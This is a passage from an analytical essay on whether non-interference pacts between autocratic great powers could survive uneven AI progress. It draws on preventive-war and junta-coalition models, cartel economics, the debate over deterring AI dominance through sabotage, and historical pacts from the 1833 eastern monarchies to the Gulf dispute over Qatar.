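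In Bas and Coe's model, much depends on chance, which affects when a nuclear programme advances and when the rival finds out. Sometimes the weapon arrives as a surprise, and sometimes the rival attacks by mistake. They report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most historical encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. They also found that slowing a programme down or monitoring it better may encourage states to seek the weapon. One plausible reason is that a rival that feels well informed will wait longer before attacking, which gives the programme more time to advance.

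Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's 2014 theory of preventive war centres on this kind of uncertainty. In their model, as Schram describes it, a state that invests in new arms cannot be sure what signal its rival will receive. The rival has to act on that signal, so it may attack a state that was not arming.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is secretly close to a breakthrough. B's spies then report a warning sign that appears 80 per cent of the time if A is close and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. The report raises the probability that A is close to 31 per cent. With the losses of 100 and 20 used above, an attack is worthwhile if that probability is over 20 per cent, so B attacks even though A is more than twice as likely not to be close as to be close.

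B's best choice changes if it can also commit a small act of sabotage, which carries a loss of only 2 and has an even chance of preventing the breakthrough. B then does best to ignore any probability below 4 per cent, use sabotage between 4 and 36 per cent, and attack above that. At 31 per cent, it sabotages A's project instead of attacking, which prevents a mistaken war. But B also acts on rumours that it would have ignored without the option of sabotage.

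Schram and Yoder reach a compatible conclusion from their own model. They dispute the view that states often fight preventive wars by mistake against rising powers with no hostile intent, arguing that limited responses make such wars unnecessary. Members of a non-interference pact would therefore fight fewer wars but commit more unjustified breaches.

### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

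*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which threats of sabotage deter bids for AI dominance. In its account, a state racing for superintelligence endangers its rivals' survival if it keeps control of the system and everyone's survival if it loses control, so rivals will disable the project before it is finished.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals deters states from seeking AI dominance by default, with no treaty required, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect. Building a data centre deep underground, for example, would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still reach it. A state could begin with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres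 or wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues add several measures to keep the arrangement from leading to war. States would explain in advance what would provoke each step, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They would also let others check that ordinary AI services were not dangerous projects, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies. All this is meant to gain time rather than last for decades.

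MAIM would allow some of what a non-interference pact forbids. Two autocrats could reconcile MAIM with their pact by adding an exception that lets each sabotage the other's bid for dominance but nothing else. They would then have to agree on what counts as such a bid.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could deter a rival from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, progress towards superintelligence is hard to observe and can come in steps too small to justify an attack. A state whose data centre is sabotaged can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. It can also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese leader might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation.

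*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that halts its programme loses essentially the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged, according to the paper as quoted in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). A threatened state may as well try for a breakthrough. For example, if A values a breakthrough at 100 and the resources needed for an attempt at 10, A will be deterred only if B has more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it.

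Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the three RAND researchers' other objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that finished first could also block the attack meant to stop it. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what the researchers called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

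Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They say critics wrongly judge MAIM as a system of retaliation. Sabotage stops a project before it succeeds, so it can work even if the victim never learns who did it. They propose a red line at the point where a large number of AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, and they expect this research to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They argue that deterrence can also work with vaguer lines, because a rival would learn from early, mild sabotage that it had gone too far. If the rival pressed on, it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

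Anonymity helps a saboteur stop a project but creates a problem for a pact, because if A cannot tell who damaged its data centre, it may blame an innocent partner. The proposed red line is also less clear than it sounds because, as Delaney notes, AI systems can take over research gradually. But as Hendrycks and Khoja answer, sabotage need not stop a project to be worth threatening, since B may be content to slow A down.

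They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The hassling model predicts this when F falls to zero.

The main RAND alternative would push F in that direction. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to hide, disperse and harden their own so that an attack would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient rather than trying to restrict the pace of progress.

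The two camps disagree about what a member that is falling behind does when sabotage stops working. Protection that stops hackers but not missiles leaves B with only the violent option. If it stops both, B is also less likely to gain anything by force, and a ruler who is unlikely to succeed today has little reason to act. RAND's approach is therefore safer once the hardening is complete than while A is still working on it.

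Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so that a rival would never face a single moment when it had to act. That would lower the risk of war, although a slow shift in power can still lead to war if it lasts long enough and the declining ruler is patient.

### How likely is an attack?

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument for MAIM, with the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if America alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If China does so, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three would happen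 is therefore roughly 25 per cent.

These estimates are one author's judgements, and he treats the three steps as largely independent. The first two matter most for a laggard's choice, and together they imply about a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage, whether or not the leader then gives way.

The last estimate is the hardest to apply to a pact between autocrats. Delaney expects Washington to back down partly because American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. An autocrat who was ahead in AI would face less such pressure. If his chance of backing down were 40 per cent instead of 60, the combined figure would fall to 17 per cent, and sabotage would more often lead to a wider conflict.

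Open attack seems less likely than subversion or sabotage. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and rates the probability of war over AGI as low in absolute terms. A later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Extracts in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) list four variables that affect the risk: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, how large their downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

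A ruler will attack only if he believes that AGI will bring a rapid, decisive and lasting military advantage, that the rival will abuse it, that force can prevent this, and that the attack will not set off a general war just as dangerous as the outcome he fears. Doubt about any one of these can hold him back. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, for example, he may think he still has time to catch up.

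The low estimate is for preventive attack, so quiet sabotage could still be common. Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This contradicts the usual view that the laggard is the greater threat. Once A has a decisive lead, it may attack to protect that lead if B tries to catch up, even though catching up is the one response that plainly keeps to the pact.

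Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty makes rulers more or less dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are likely to miscalculate, so faster progress could be stabilising. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (abstract reposted by an Argentine defence university) finds that uncertainty could make preventive action more or less likely. Leaders may fear the worst, or they may refuse to take a great risk over a danger whose size and date they cannot judge.

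Exercises offer a little evidence on how officials' beliefs affect their choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants advised the American government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought that AGI gave a lasting edge to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, and an autocrat faces fewer of those.

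## Does a third great power make the pact steadier?

A third autocratic great power, C, could help B resist A or help A get rid of B. A pact of three therefore depends on whether any two members would gain by turning on the other, and on what those two could then do to each other.

### When three rulers can hold together

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied this problem for juntas and other ruling groups in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published as a journal article in 2008 under the title *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power and cannot make binding promises. Any subgroup with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else. Those who remain share the benefits of office in proportion to their power, so each member wants the group to be small, as long as he is still in it.

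A ruler who helps to remove a colleague may be the next to go. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call a group self-enforcing if no smaller group within it both holds a majority of the full group's power and is itself safe from further purges. A ruler alone is always safe, so we can work out which pairs are safe, and then which groups of three.

Four axioms determine who ends up in power. The ruling group must consist of existing members, hold a majority of the power and be self-enforcing. If several groups qualify, the one with the least total power rules, because its members get larger shares. The table applies these axioms to three cases.

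| Powers | Power needed to remove the rest | Who could do it | Which of these would be safe afterwards | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | More than 6 | Any pair | None | All three |
| 3, 4 and 8 | More than 7.5 | 8 alone, or 8 with either partner | 8 alone | 8 |
| 4, 4 and 5 | More than 6.5 | Any pair | The two 4s | The two 4s |

Suppose A has 5 units of power, B has 4 and C has 3. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then hold a majority and could remove his ally. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three survive. If A grows to 8, he outweighs the other two combined and needs no ally to remove them.

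In the last case, the two equals can safely remove the strongest ruler because neither could then overpower the other. Each raises his share of the benefits from 31 to 50 per cent. A small lead can thus endanger its holder, although he would be safe if he were stronger than both partners combined. The danger comes from the equality of the other two, who would remove a ruler with a power of 3 in the same way. If their powers differed even slightly, at 4 and 4.1, the weaker would no longer trust the stronger, and the leader would be safe.

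Acemoglu and colleagues find that under majority rule, pairs are almost never self-enforcing, so they expect juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two. In their model, the stronger member of an unequal pair removes the weaker one and suffers nothing. In the cartel model, an unequal pair can survive because the weaker member can still retaliate. If great powers were as easy to remove as members of a junta, an unequal pact would need a third member to survive.

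A fourth member could undo this. If the members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 6, the three weakest together hold a majority. They can trust one another because none of them outweighs the other two combined, so they remove the strongest.

The three-member pact also depends on the weaker rulers looking ahead. If the stronger ally takes one period to turn on the weaker, C would get three sevenths of the benefits for one period by joining B against A, and nothing after that. Under the pact, C gets a quarter in every period, so it refuses to join B if its discount factor is above 0.42. B refuses an offer from A if its discount factor is above 0.25.

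### When the three grow at different speeds

*Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (1987), by Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook, examines states that grow at different rates. In its framework, as in the theory of juntas, a state or coalition with more than half of all resources can eliminate the rest. But a threatened state can protect itself by giving resources to another. Suppose A has 5 units, B has 4 and C has 3. If C gives A one unit, A has 6, B has 4 and C has 2. A then has exactly half, so nobody can defeat it, and if it tried to take more, B and C would have to unite against it.

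Uneven growth upsets this settlement. If A grows by 10 per cent in the next period while the others stand still, it holds 52 per cent of all resources and can eliminate them both. Giving resources to the strongest state therefore protects the others only briefly if that state is also growing fastest, and they have a motive to attack while they still can.

They may also find it easier to cooperate than the members of a junta do. B and C, with 7 between them, could defeat A while it has 5 and divide its resources so that each has 6 and neither can overpower the other. But two autocrats who replaced a third country's ruler would find its army and engineers harder to divide, and if one gained more influence over the new government, the other would be in danger.

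If B and C cannot divide the gains from stopping A equally, C may do nothing even though its ruler foresees the threat. Suppose A grows by 20 per cent a period from its original 5. After two periods it has 7.2 and outweighs the others. If C helps B stop A, B can remove C next, whereas if C waits, A will not be able to remove it for two periods. C's ruler may therefore choose to wait, and B cannot stop A without him.

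### Why cartels prefer fewer members

The economics of cartels suggests the opposite, that collusion is harder to sustain with more members. For identical firms, Ivaldi and colleagues show that the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of firms, so it rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. Each new firm shrinks every member's share of the profit, so a firm that cheats has more to take from the others and less to lose when collusion ends.

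Laboratory markets show the same pattern. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) found some collusion with two firms. Three firms usually produced about as much as they would have without colluding, and four or five never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier experiments with two new ones involving 368 people. Collusion declined from two firms to three, and again from three to four.

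This arithmetic doesn't carry over directly to pacts, because rulers don't divide a fixed profit. A new member is another ruler a cheat could subvert, but also another who could retaliate. Suppose that three evenly matched rulers each get the earlier payoffs of 10, 16 and 4 from each partner. If A subverts B, it gains 6 for one period. If B and C both retaliate, A loses 12 in every later period, and the threshold discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If only B retaliates, the threshold stays at 0.5, the same as without C.

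C may well prefer to leave the punishment to B. Firms have a related problem, because a firm that cuts its price to punish a cheat hurts every other seller too. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) note in *Institutional Authority and Collusion* that this weakens the threat of punishment in markets with many firms. Subversion is easier to aim at one target than a price cut is. It is closer to the "fighting ships" that shipping companies chartered to compete directly with a particular rival, according to a European court case that Ivaldi and colleagues cite.

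But C still loses something by taking part in the punishment. If it would lose 6 by joining in for one period, and 54 if A later turned on it, joining is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of A turning on it by more than 11 percentage points. C will be most willing to help when it believes it is A's next target.

If the smaller members do act together, cartel theory also implies that a third member can make the pact steadier. In the model of firms with limited capacity, stability depends on the smaller firms' combined capacity, up to the size of the market. The threshold for a leader with one partner half its size is 0.67, and it falls to 0.5 if a second partner of that size joins. In both theories, the leader's strength matters relative to that of all its partners combined, although in the theory of juntas the partners must also be able to trust each other.

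Real cartels show no simple link between size and duration. In one American sample that Levenstein and Suslow review, 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted six years or more, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. Prosecutors may have caught large cartels more often, and very small groups may not have needed an explicit agreement, so these figures don't show that size helps. Among recent international cartels, those with more than about half a dozen firms relied on an industry association or a government to organise them, but three rulers could manage with regular summits.

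### A great power outside the pact

A pact between China and Russia would leave out the United States, whose closest equivalent for a cartel is an outside firm that may enter the market and compete. Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that an outsider enters in each period with probability μ and wipes out the profits from collusion in that period. The threshold for two equal firms rises to 1/(2 − μ), which is 0.56 if the chance of entry is 20 per cent and 0.67 if it is 50 per cent. It rises because the members have less to lose from a price war, as with the risk of a breakthrough.

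The same formula applies to the even pact if an outside power sometimes causes a ruler so much trouble at home that his partner's restraint is worth nothing to him in that period. But the entry model leaves out the possibility that a ruler under attack from outside values his partner's restraint more, because a second enemy would then be more dangerous to him.

The theory of juntas can include a third great power. Suppose A has a power of 5, B has 3 and the outside power has 7. A could overpower B, but it would then face a stronger rival alone. Together, A and B have 8, which is more than the outsider's 7. A therefore has a reason to protect B's regime even if B can't retaliate. This reason disappears if A grows past 10, because A can then defeat the other two combined. If the outsider grows past 8, it can defeat A and B together, and their pact no longer protects them.

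Cartels can also last for years without including every large producer. Bos and Harrington (2010) describe a European industrial tubes cartel that lasted 13 years with about 75 to 85 per cent of production, while at least two significant producers stayed out. Another cartel's share of the world market fell from 70 to 52 per cent. An outsider in AI could do more damage than either example suggests, because it might develop a system that makes the members' combined strength irrelevant.

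### How far great powers resemble a junta

In the theory of juntas, rulers lose nothing by removing a member. Great powers would suffer losses, but these would have to be large to outweigh the gain. When the three rulers have strengths of 4, 4 and 5, removing the strongest gives each of the other two an extra 19 per cent of the total benefits in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gain is worth almost twice the total benefits of one period.

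Defenders also have advantages, so attackers may need much more than a bare majority. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this by raising the share of power that a purge requires. The table applies their axioms to a group whose members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, which is stable under majority rule.

| Share of power that attackers must exceed | Ruler whom the others remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
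| 58% | The strongest |
| 60% | The weakest |
| 65% | The middle one |
| 75% | None |

Better defences can therefore break up a stable pact. They make it harder to remove a ruler, but they also protect the attackers from each other afterwards, so two rulers who previously could not trust each other now can. Only very strong defences make everyone safe. If AI improves regime security gradually, the pact could pass through a dangerous middle stage.

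Nuclear weapons come close to providing this very strong defence against invasion, since no coalition could conquer a country with a secure arsenal without suffering unacceptable losses. They protect a ruler less well against a coup that foreign agencies help to organise, especially if he cannot prove who was behind it. The theory is therefore a better guide to joint subversion than to war between nuclear powers.

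Power also takes several forms. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but a far smaller economy than China, and AI adds another form of power. If A has the better AI and B the larger arsenal, each may think it would prevail over the other. Neither then has the fear that kept the weaker ally from joining a purge, so both may be willing to remove C.

Fast AI progress makes these judgements even harder. Two laggards need time to share intelligence, agree on a plan and divide the expected gains, and the leader may outgrow them before they finish. Their own ranking may also change, so a partner that looks equal today may be dominant next year. B and C could reduce this risk by giving each other copies of their best models, which would keep them level and make each a safer ally.

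## What happened to earlier pacts between autocrats when power shifted?

For about two centuries, autocrats have promised to protect one another's regimes or leave them alone, and in several cases one partner then grew much stronger or weaker. Conquest, revolution, industry and nuclear weapons caused those shifts, so the cases are only analogies for AI. But real rulers in these cases had to choose between keeping a promise and exploiting a partner's weakness.

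| Pact | Main promise | How power moved | Was cheating visible? | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Prussia and Russia, from 1833 | Help against revolution | Prussia overtook Austria in 1866, and Russia grew quickly before 1914 | Mostly | Each at some point, usually during a war |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939 | No attack, no Polish agitation | Germany defeated France in 1940 | Stalin had warnings and discounted them | Germany, in 1941 |
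| Soviet Union and China, 1950 | Alliance and non-interference | China tested nuclear weapons from 1964 | Yes | Both, without a full war |
| Iran and Iraq, 1975 | No subversion, in return for a new river border | Revolution weakened Iran's army in 1979 | Yes | Both, then Iraq invaded in 1980 |
| Gulf monarchies, 2013 and 2014 | No help for one another's opponents | Qatar lost its main ally in 2013 | Broadcasts yes, payments less so | Each side blamed the other |
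| Organisation of African Unity, 1963 | No subversion | Many local shifts | Often hidden at first | Many members |
| China and Russia, 2001 | No harbouring of hostile groups | China pulled far ahead economically | Spying, but no known plot against either ruler | Neither so far |

### The eastern monarchies

In September 1833 the emperors of Austria and Russia met at Münchengrätz in Bohemia and guaranteed each other's Polish lands against revolt. A month later Prussia joined them in a secret convention that let any of the three monarchs call on the others for help against unrest at home. Tsar Nicholas I honoured this in 1849 by sending about 200,000 soldiers to crush a Hungarian revolution that threatened the Austrian emperor. Five years later, during the Crimean War, Austria threatened to join Britain and France against him and forced his army out of what is now Romania. Austria wanted Russia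 away from the Danube, but it did not try to topple the tsar.

The largest shift within the group came in 1866, when Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks. During the war, the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck showed he was willing to subvert a fellow monarch by arming a legion of Hungarian prisoners under György Klapka, an exiled revolutionary general. He dropped the Hungarians once Austria accepted Prussian control of Germany, and he left the Austrian emperor on the throne because he expected to need him as an ally. In 1873 the three rulers formed a new league.

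An outside threat helps explain such restraint. According to The Marathon Initiative (2023), Bismarck and his Austrian predecessor Metternich both faced danger from two sides, one of them a France prone to revolution, and both sought a stable order based on mutual restraint. Rendall (2006) examined four crises between 1814 and 1840 in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe* and found that rivals' power held Russia, Prussia and France back, but that all three also restrained themselves. Russia, for instance, passed up a chance to topple the Ottoman Empire in 1829. These cases concern conquest more than subversion, but they suggest that strong autocracies don't take every opportunity they get.

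The Three Emperors' League lapsed in 1887 because Austria and Russia could not agree about Bulgaria. By 1914 German generals feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong to beat, which gave them a clear motive for preventive war. Once the two empires were at war, Germany funded Russian revolutionaries, and in April 1917, after the tsar had abdicated, it sent Lenin home from Switzerland by train. The help for Lenin shows what former partners will do in wartime, but it is poor evidence about why the partnership ended.

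A later, shorter pact was the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk of March 1918, in which Germany and Lenin's government promised not to agitate against each other's governments. Soviet Russia was far weaker and had just given up a large part of its territory, yet its embassy in Berlin financed German revolutionaries. Germany expelled the ambassador in November, days before the Kaiser fell. The Bolsheviks cheated because they expected the German regime to collapse before it could punish them. Their behavior departs from the cartel model, in which a weak member has so much to lose from retaliation that it has little reason to cheat.

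### Hitler and Stalin

The German–Soviet pact of August 1939 was mainly a ten-year non-aggression treaty, with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between the two countries. Another secret protocol in September came closer to a non-interference pact. Both governments agreed to suppress any Polish agitation on their own soil that affected the other's territory, and to tell each other how they were doing it. Moscow also toned down its anti-fascist propaganda and handed some exiled German communists to Hitler's police.

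Stalin had expected a long war in the west that would exhaust Germany. Instead, France fell in June 1940, and within weeks Hitler told his generals to prepare an attack on the Soviet Union. In January 1941 he argued that it was better to strike while the Red Army was badly led and poorly equipped. He therefore had a reason to attack before the Red Army improved, and he was also confident that he would win quickly.

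But Hitler had written about conquering land in the east since the 1920s, and he might have invaded whatever the trend in Soviet strength. No concession could have satisfied him for long, and Stalin was still delivering grain and oil when Germany invaded in June 1941. The Nazi-Soviet pact is therefore weak evidence about rulers who would accept a stable pact if they could trust it.

A ruler can see the signs of a breach and still misread them. Stalin, for example, received many warnings about the German build-up, but he thought it was meant to pressure him ahead of new demands, and he feared that mobilising would provoke an attack.

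### Moscow and China's bomb

The Soviet Union and China pledged in their 1950 treaty of alliance not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. They later quarrelled over ideology and the leadership of world communism. In November 1964, weeks after Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power, the Soviet defence minister told a Chinese delegation in Moscow that the Chinese should now get rid of Mao. Soviet leaders apologised and said the minister had been drunk, but the remark convinced the Chinese that the Soviet leadership wanted Mao replaced.

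China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, and the two countries nearly went to all-out war (Fitsanakis, 2025, *Leaked counterintelligence document reveals Russian concerns about Chinese spying*). That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites.

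Moscow had a strong motive for a preventive strike because it was much more powerful than China and its advantage was shrinking, but it did not attack. Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon, and a strike might have started a long war against a country of some 800 million people. The United States also opposed a strike. Alternatively, the threat may have been a bluff to bring China to the negotiating table. If so, it worked, since border talks began in October.

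Each of these explanations is encouraging for a laggard that fears attack. China's arsenal was tiny compared with the Soviet one, but it was enough to make the outcome of a strike uncertain. Although the friendship had collapsed and each side wanted the other's leaders gone, China kept growing stronger and the Soviet Union did not start a preventive war.

### Iran, Iraq and the Kurds

Iran and Iraq made one of the clearest bargains over subversion. In the early 1970s the Shah of Iran, with American and Israeli help, armed Kurdish rebels in northern Iraq. The Iraqi army could not defeat them while the border stayed open. In March 1975 the Shah and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, reached an agreement at a summit of oil exporters in Algiers.

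In *The Algiers Accord* (1975), as reproduced by Pars Times, the two states agreed to mark out their land border under older agreements and divide their river border along the thalweg, the deepest line of the main channel. They also agreed to watch the border closely to "put an end to all infiltrations of a subversive nature". They declared these terms inseparable, so that breaking one would violate the spirit of the whole agreement.

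Iraq had previously claimed almost the entire river, the Shatt al-Arab, up to the Iranian bank. Iraq, the weaker member, thus gave up territory to get Iran to stop interfering. Iran closed the border, and the Kurdish rebellion collapsed within weeks. Iraq also kept its side of the pact. In October 1978, at the Shah's request, it forced out Ayatollah Khomeini, who had spent 13 years in exile there. Khomeini moved to France, where journalists gave him a far larger audience, and the Shah's regime fell four months later.

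The revolution replaced Iran's ruler and weakened its military. The new government purged the army's officers and lost its supply of American weapons. It also had no wish to protect Saddam, and Khomeini publicly urged Iraqis to overthrow him. Iraq backed Arab separatists inside Iran and exiles who were plotting a coup, and each government knew what the other was doing.

In September 1980 Saddam declared the agreement void, saying Iran had already broken it. He invaded five days later. The negotiators had made the terms inseparable to protect the agreement, but this let him argue that Iranian meddling also voided the border terms.

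Saddam had reason to attack whether he was greedy or afraid. Iran was unusually weak, so he could hope for a quick victory. But Iran had about three times Iraq's population and was likely to recover, and its revolution might appeal to Iraq's Shia majority. He also resented having given up the river. The timing fits all of these motives, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

It does reveal a flaw in the deal. Iraq ceded territory permanently in return for restraint that Iran had to renew every year. A new Iranian ruler could keep the river and resume the subversion, and Iraq could take the territory back only by force. Rulers would avoid this problem if the concession also came year by year, as with cheap energy, and stopped when the interference resumed.

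During their eight-year war, Iran and Iraq each backed the other's rebels and at times sent troops to fight alongside them. *Mutual Interventions in Africa* (Duursma and Tamm, 2021) mentions an Iranian offensive with Kurdish fighters in 1987 and an Iraqi one with the Mujahedin-e-Khalq, an Iranian opposition group, in 1988. Saddam accepted the 1975 border again in August 1990, when he had just invaded Kuwait and needed his troops elsewhere. According to Sovereign Limits, a boundary database, Iran and Iraq have since announced that they intend to resume implementing the 1975 boundary agreement, and they signed border security agreements in 2023 and 2025. Iraq had an elected government by then, so these were not deals between two autocrats.

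### The Gulf monarchs and Qatar

Qatar had used its gas wealth and its television station, Al Jazeera, to support the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the Saudi and Emirati rulers saw as a threat to their thrones. In July 2013 Egypt's army removed the country's Brotherhood president, with Saudi and Emirati approval, and Qatar lost its most important ally. Qatar's new emir, aged 33, signed the first Riyadh agreement that November.

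The signatories promised not to support the Brotherhood, or any faction in Yemen that could threaten its neighbours. Egypt Today's *CNN documents prove Qatar violated GCC agreement* (2017) includes a translation of these clauses. The Egyptian outlet sided against Qatar, but its translation is consistent with the account by CNN (2017), which first published the documents.

The first dispute over compliance came within four months, in March 2014, when Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain withdrew their ambassadors from Qatar and accused it of ignoring its promise not to interfere. That November, leaders from every Gulf monarchy except Oman met in Riyadh and agreed to a supplement. The supplement treated a breach of any article as a breach of the whole agreement, gave members one month to comply, and required them to end hostile media coverage of Egypt, which was not a party to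 the pact.

The leaders assigned monitoring to their intelligence chiefs, who would report to them regularly. The intelligence chiefs of Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain had all signed the monitoring report on which the supplement was based. This arrangement meant the monarchs didn't have to admit foreign inspectors, but it let Qatar, the member under suspicion, influence the findings.

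Al Jazeera closed its Egyptian channel, and relations improved for about two and a half years. In June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it. They issued 13 demands, which included closing Al Jazeera, halting work on a Turkish military base and no longer granting citizenship to the four countries' nationals. In a joint statement published by CNN, they said the demands merely enforced the Riyadh terms. Qatar answered that the demands were unrelated to the agreements, and that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had never used the agreed procedure for complaints. Its Government Communications Office accused the boycotting states of trying to destabilise Qatar's government.

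Each side could cite the text, because members could take steps to protect their security if a partner failed to comply but were supposed to raise complaints privately first. Detecting interference was only part of the problem. Al Jazeera's broadcasts were public, but the members disagreed about whether critical reporting counted as interference.

One event was hard to attribute. In May 2017, years before AI made convincing forgeries easy to produce, hackers helped start the crisis by posting false quotations from the emir on the website of Qatar's state news agency. Media in the boycotting countries kept repeating the quotations after Qatar had disowned them. American intelligence officials reportedly concluded that the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied.

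The boycotting states may also have thought the moment was right. President Trump had just visited Riyadh, and he at first appeared to support them. That August the Saudi king received a little-known member of Qatar's ruling family who lived abroad, and Saudi media promoted him. It looked as if Saudi Arabia was seeking a replacement for Qatar's emir. If so, the stronger members were breaking the pact they claimed to enforce.

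Their pressure failed because Qatar had outside help. Turkey, a rival of the boycotting states, sent troops, Iran opened its airspace, and the United States kept its large air base in the country. In January 2021, after three and a half years, the boycotting states restored relations at Al-Ula in Saudi Arabia without securing their main demands. Qatar dropped its legal complaints against them, but Al Jazeera stayed on the air and the Turkish base stayed open. A great power lagging in AI might also turn to an outside power, though few could protect it as effectively as Qatar's partners protected a small state.

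### Africa's ban on subversion

Multilateral bans on subversion have a poor record. Most members of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) were one-party states or military regimes for much of its history. Its 1963 charter condemned "subversive activities on the part of neighbouring States", and its heads of government issued a separate declaration on subversion in 1965.

Duursma and Tamm measured one serious kind of violation, the mutual intervention, in which two states support rebels in each other's countries at the same time. They found 23 cases in Africa between 1960 and 2010, involving 15 pairs of states and lasting a combined 117 years. African states fought only nine direct conflicts with each other, lasting 14 years in total. In 20 of the 23 mutual interventions, both governments belonged to the OAU or its successor, the African Union. The other three pitted a member against white-minority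 South Africa or Rhodesia, which were not members.

The count leaves out very small rebel groups, coup plots and cases in which only one state interfered, so it understates how often the ban failed. Still, most of Africa's more than a hundred pairs of neighbouring states never fought in this way.

In 22 of the 23 cases, at least one government had come to power through revolution or a liberation struggle, or had a revolutionary ideology. Such governments were common in Africa, and Duursma and Tamm did not compare these pairs with neighbours that left each other alone, so the share exaggerates how much revolution raises the risk. The pattern fits the Iranian case, in which a new kind of ruler damaged the pact as much as the change in military strength did. A pact strained by uneven AI progress might therefore survive until one member changes its ruler, and then collapse immediately.

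Rulers who backed each other's rebels often managed to stop by agreement. Both sides kept ten of the 13 direct deals to end this support. Duursma and Tamm counted a deal as kept if support stopped by the following calendar year, so some of the kept deals did not last long. Seven of the 15 pairs of states later resumed their support, and Ethiopia and Sudan backed each other's rebels in three separate periods.

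South Africa broke two of the three deals that only one side kept. In the better-known case, the Nkomati Accord of 1984, Mozambique stopped helping the African National Congress, and South Africa promised to stop helping the Renamo rebels but kept supplying them in secret. Mozambique obtained proof only in 1985, when troops captured diaries at a rebel base. South Africa was so much stronger that it had little to fear from Mozambique even after the discovery. Its government was a racial oligarchy that held elections among whites, so the accord was not quite a pact between autocrats.

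In *Combat, commitment, and the termination of Africa's mutual interventions*, Tamm and Duursma (2022) argue that two governments that back each other's rebels are likely to settle only if neither is losing to the rebels at home. If one is losing, the other has the advantage and is neither willing nor able to make a believable promise. Chad and Sudan, for example, settled only when each was winning against the rebels the other supported. Third-party threats, pressure and guarantees could not explain the timing.

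The theory rests on a few cases, only one of them traced in detail. If it also holds for great powers, AI that made both regimes safer would help a pact, but AI that protected only one would leave that regime with no reason to settle with the other.

### Russia and China since 2001

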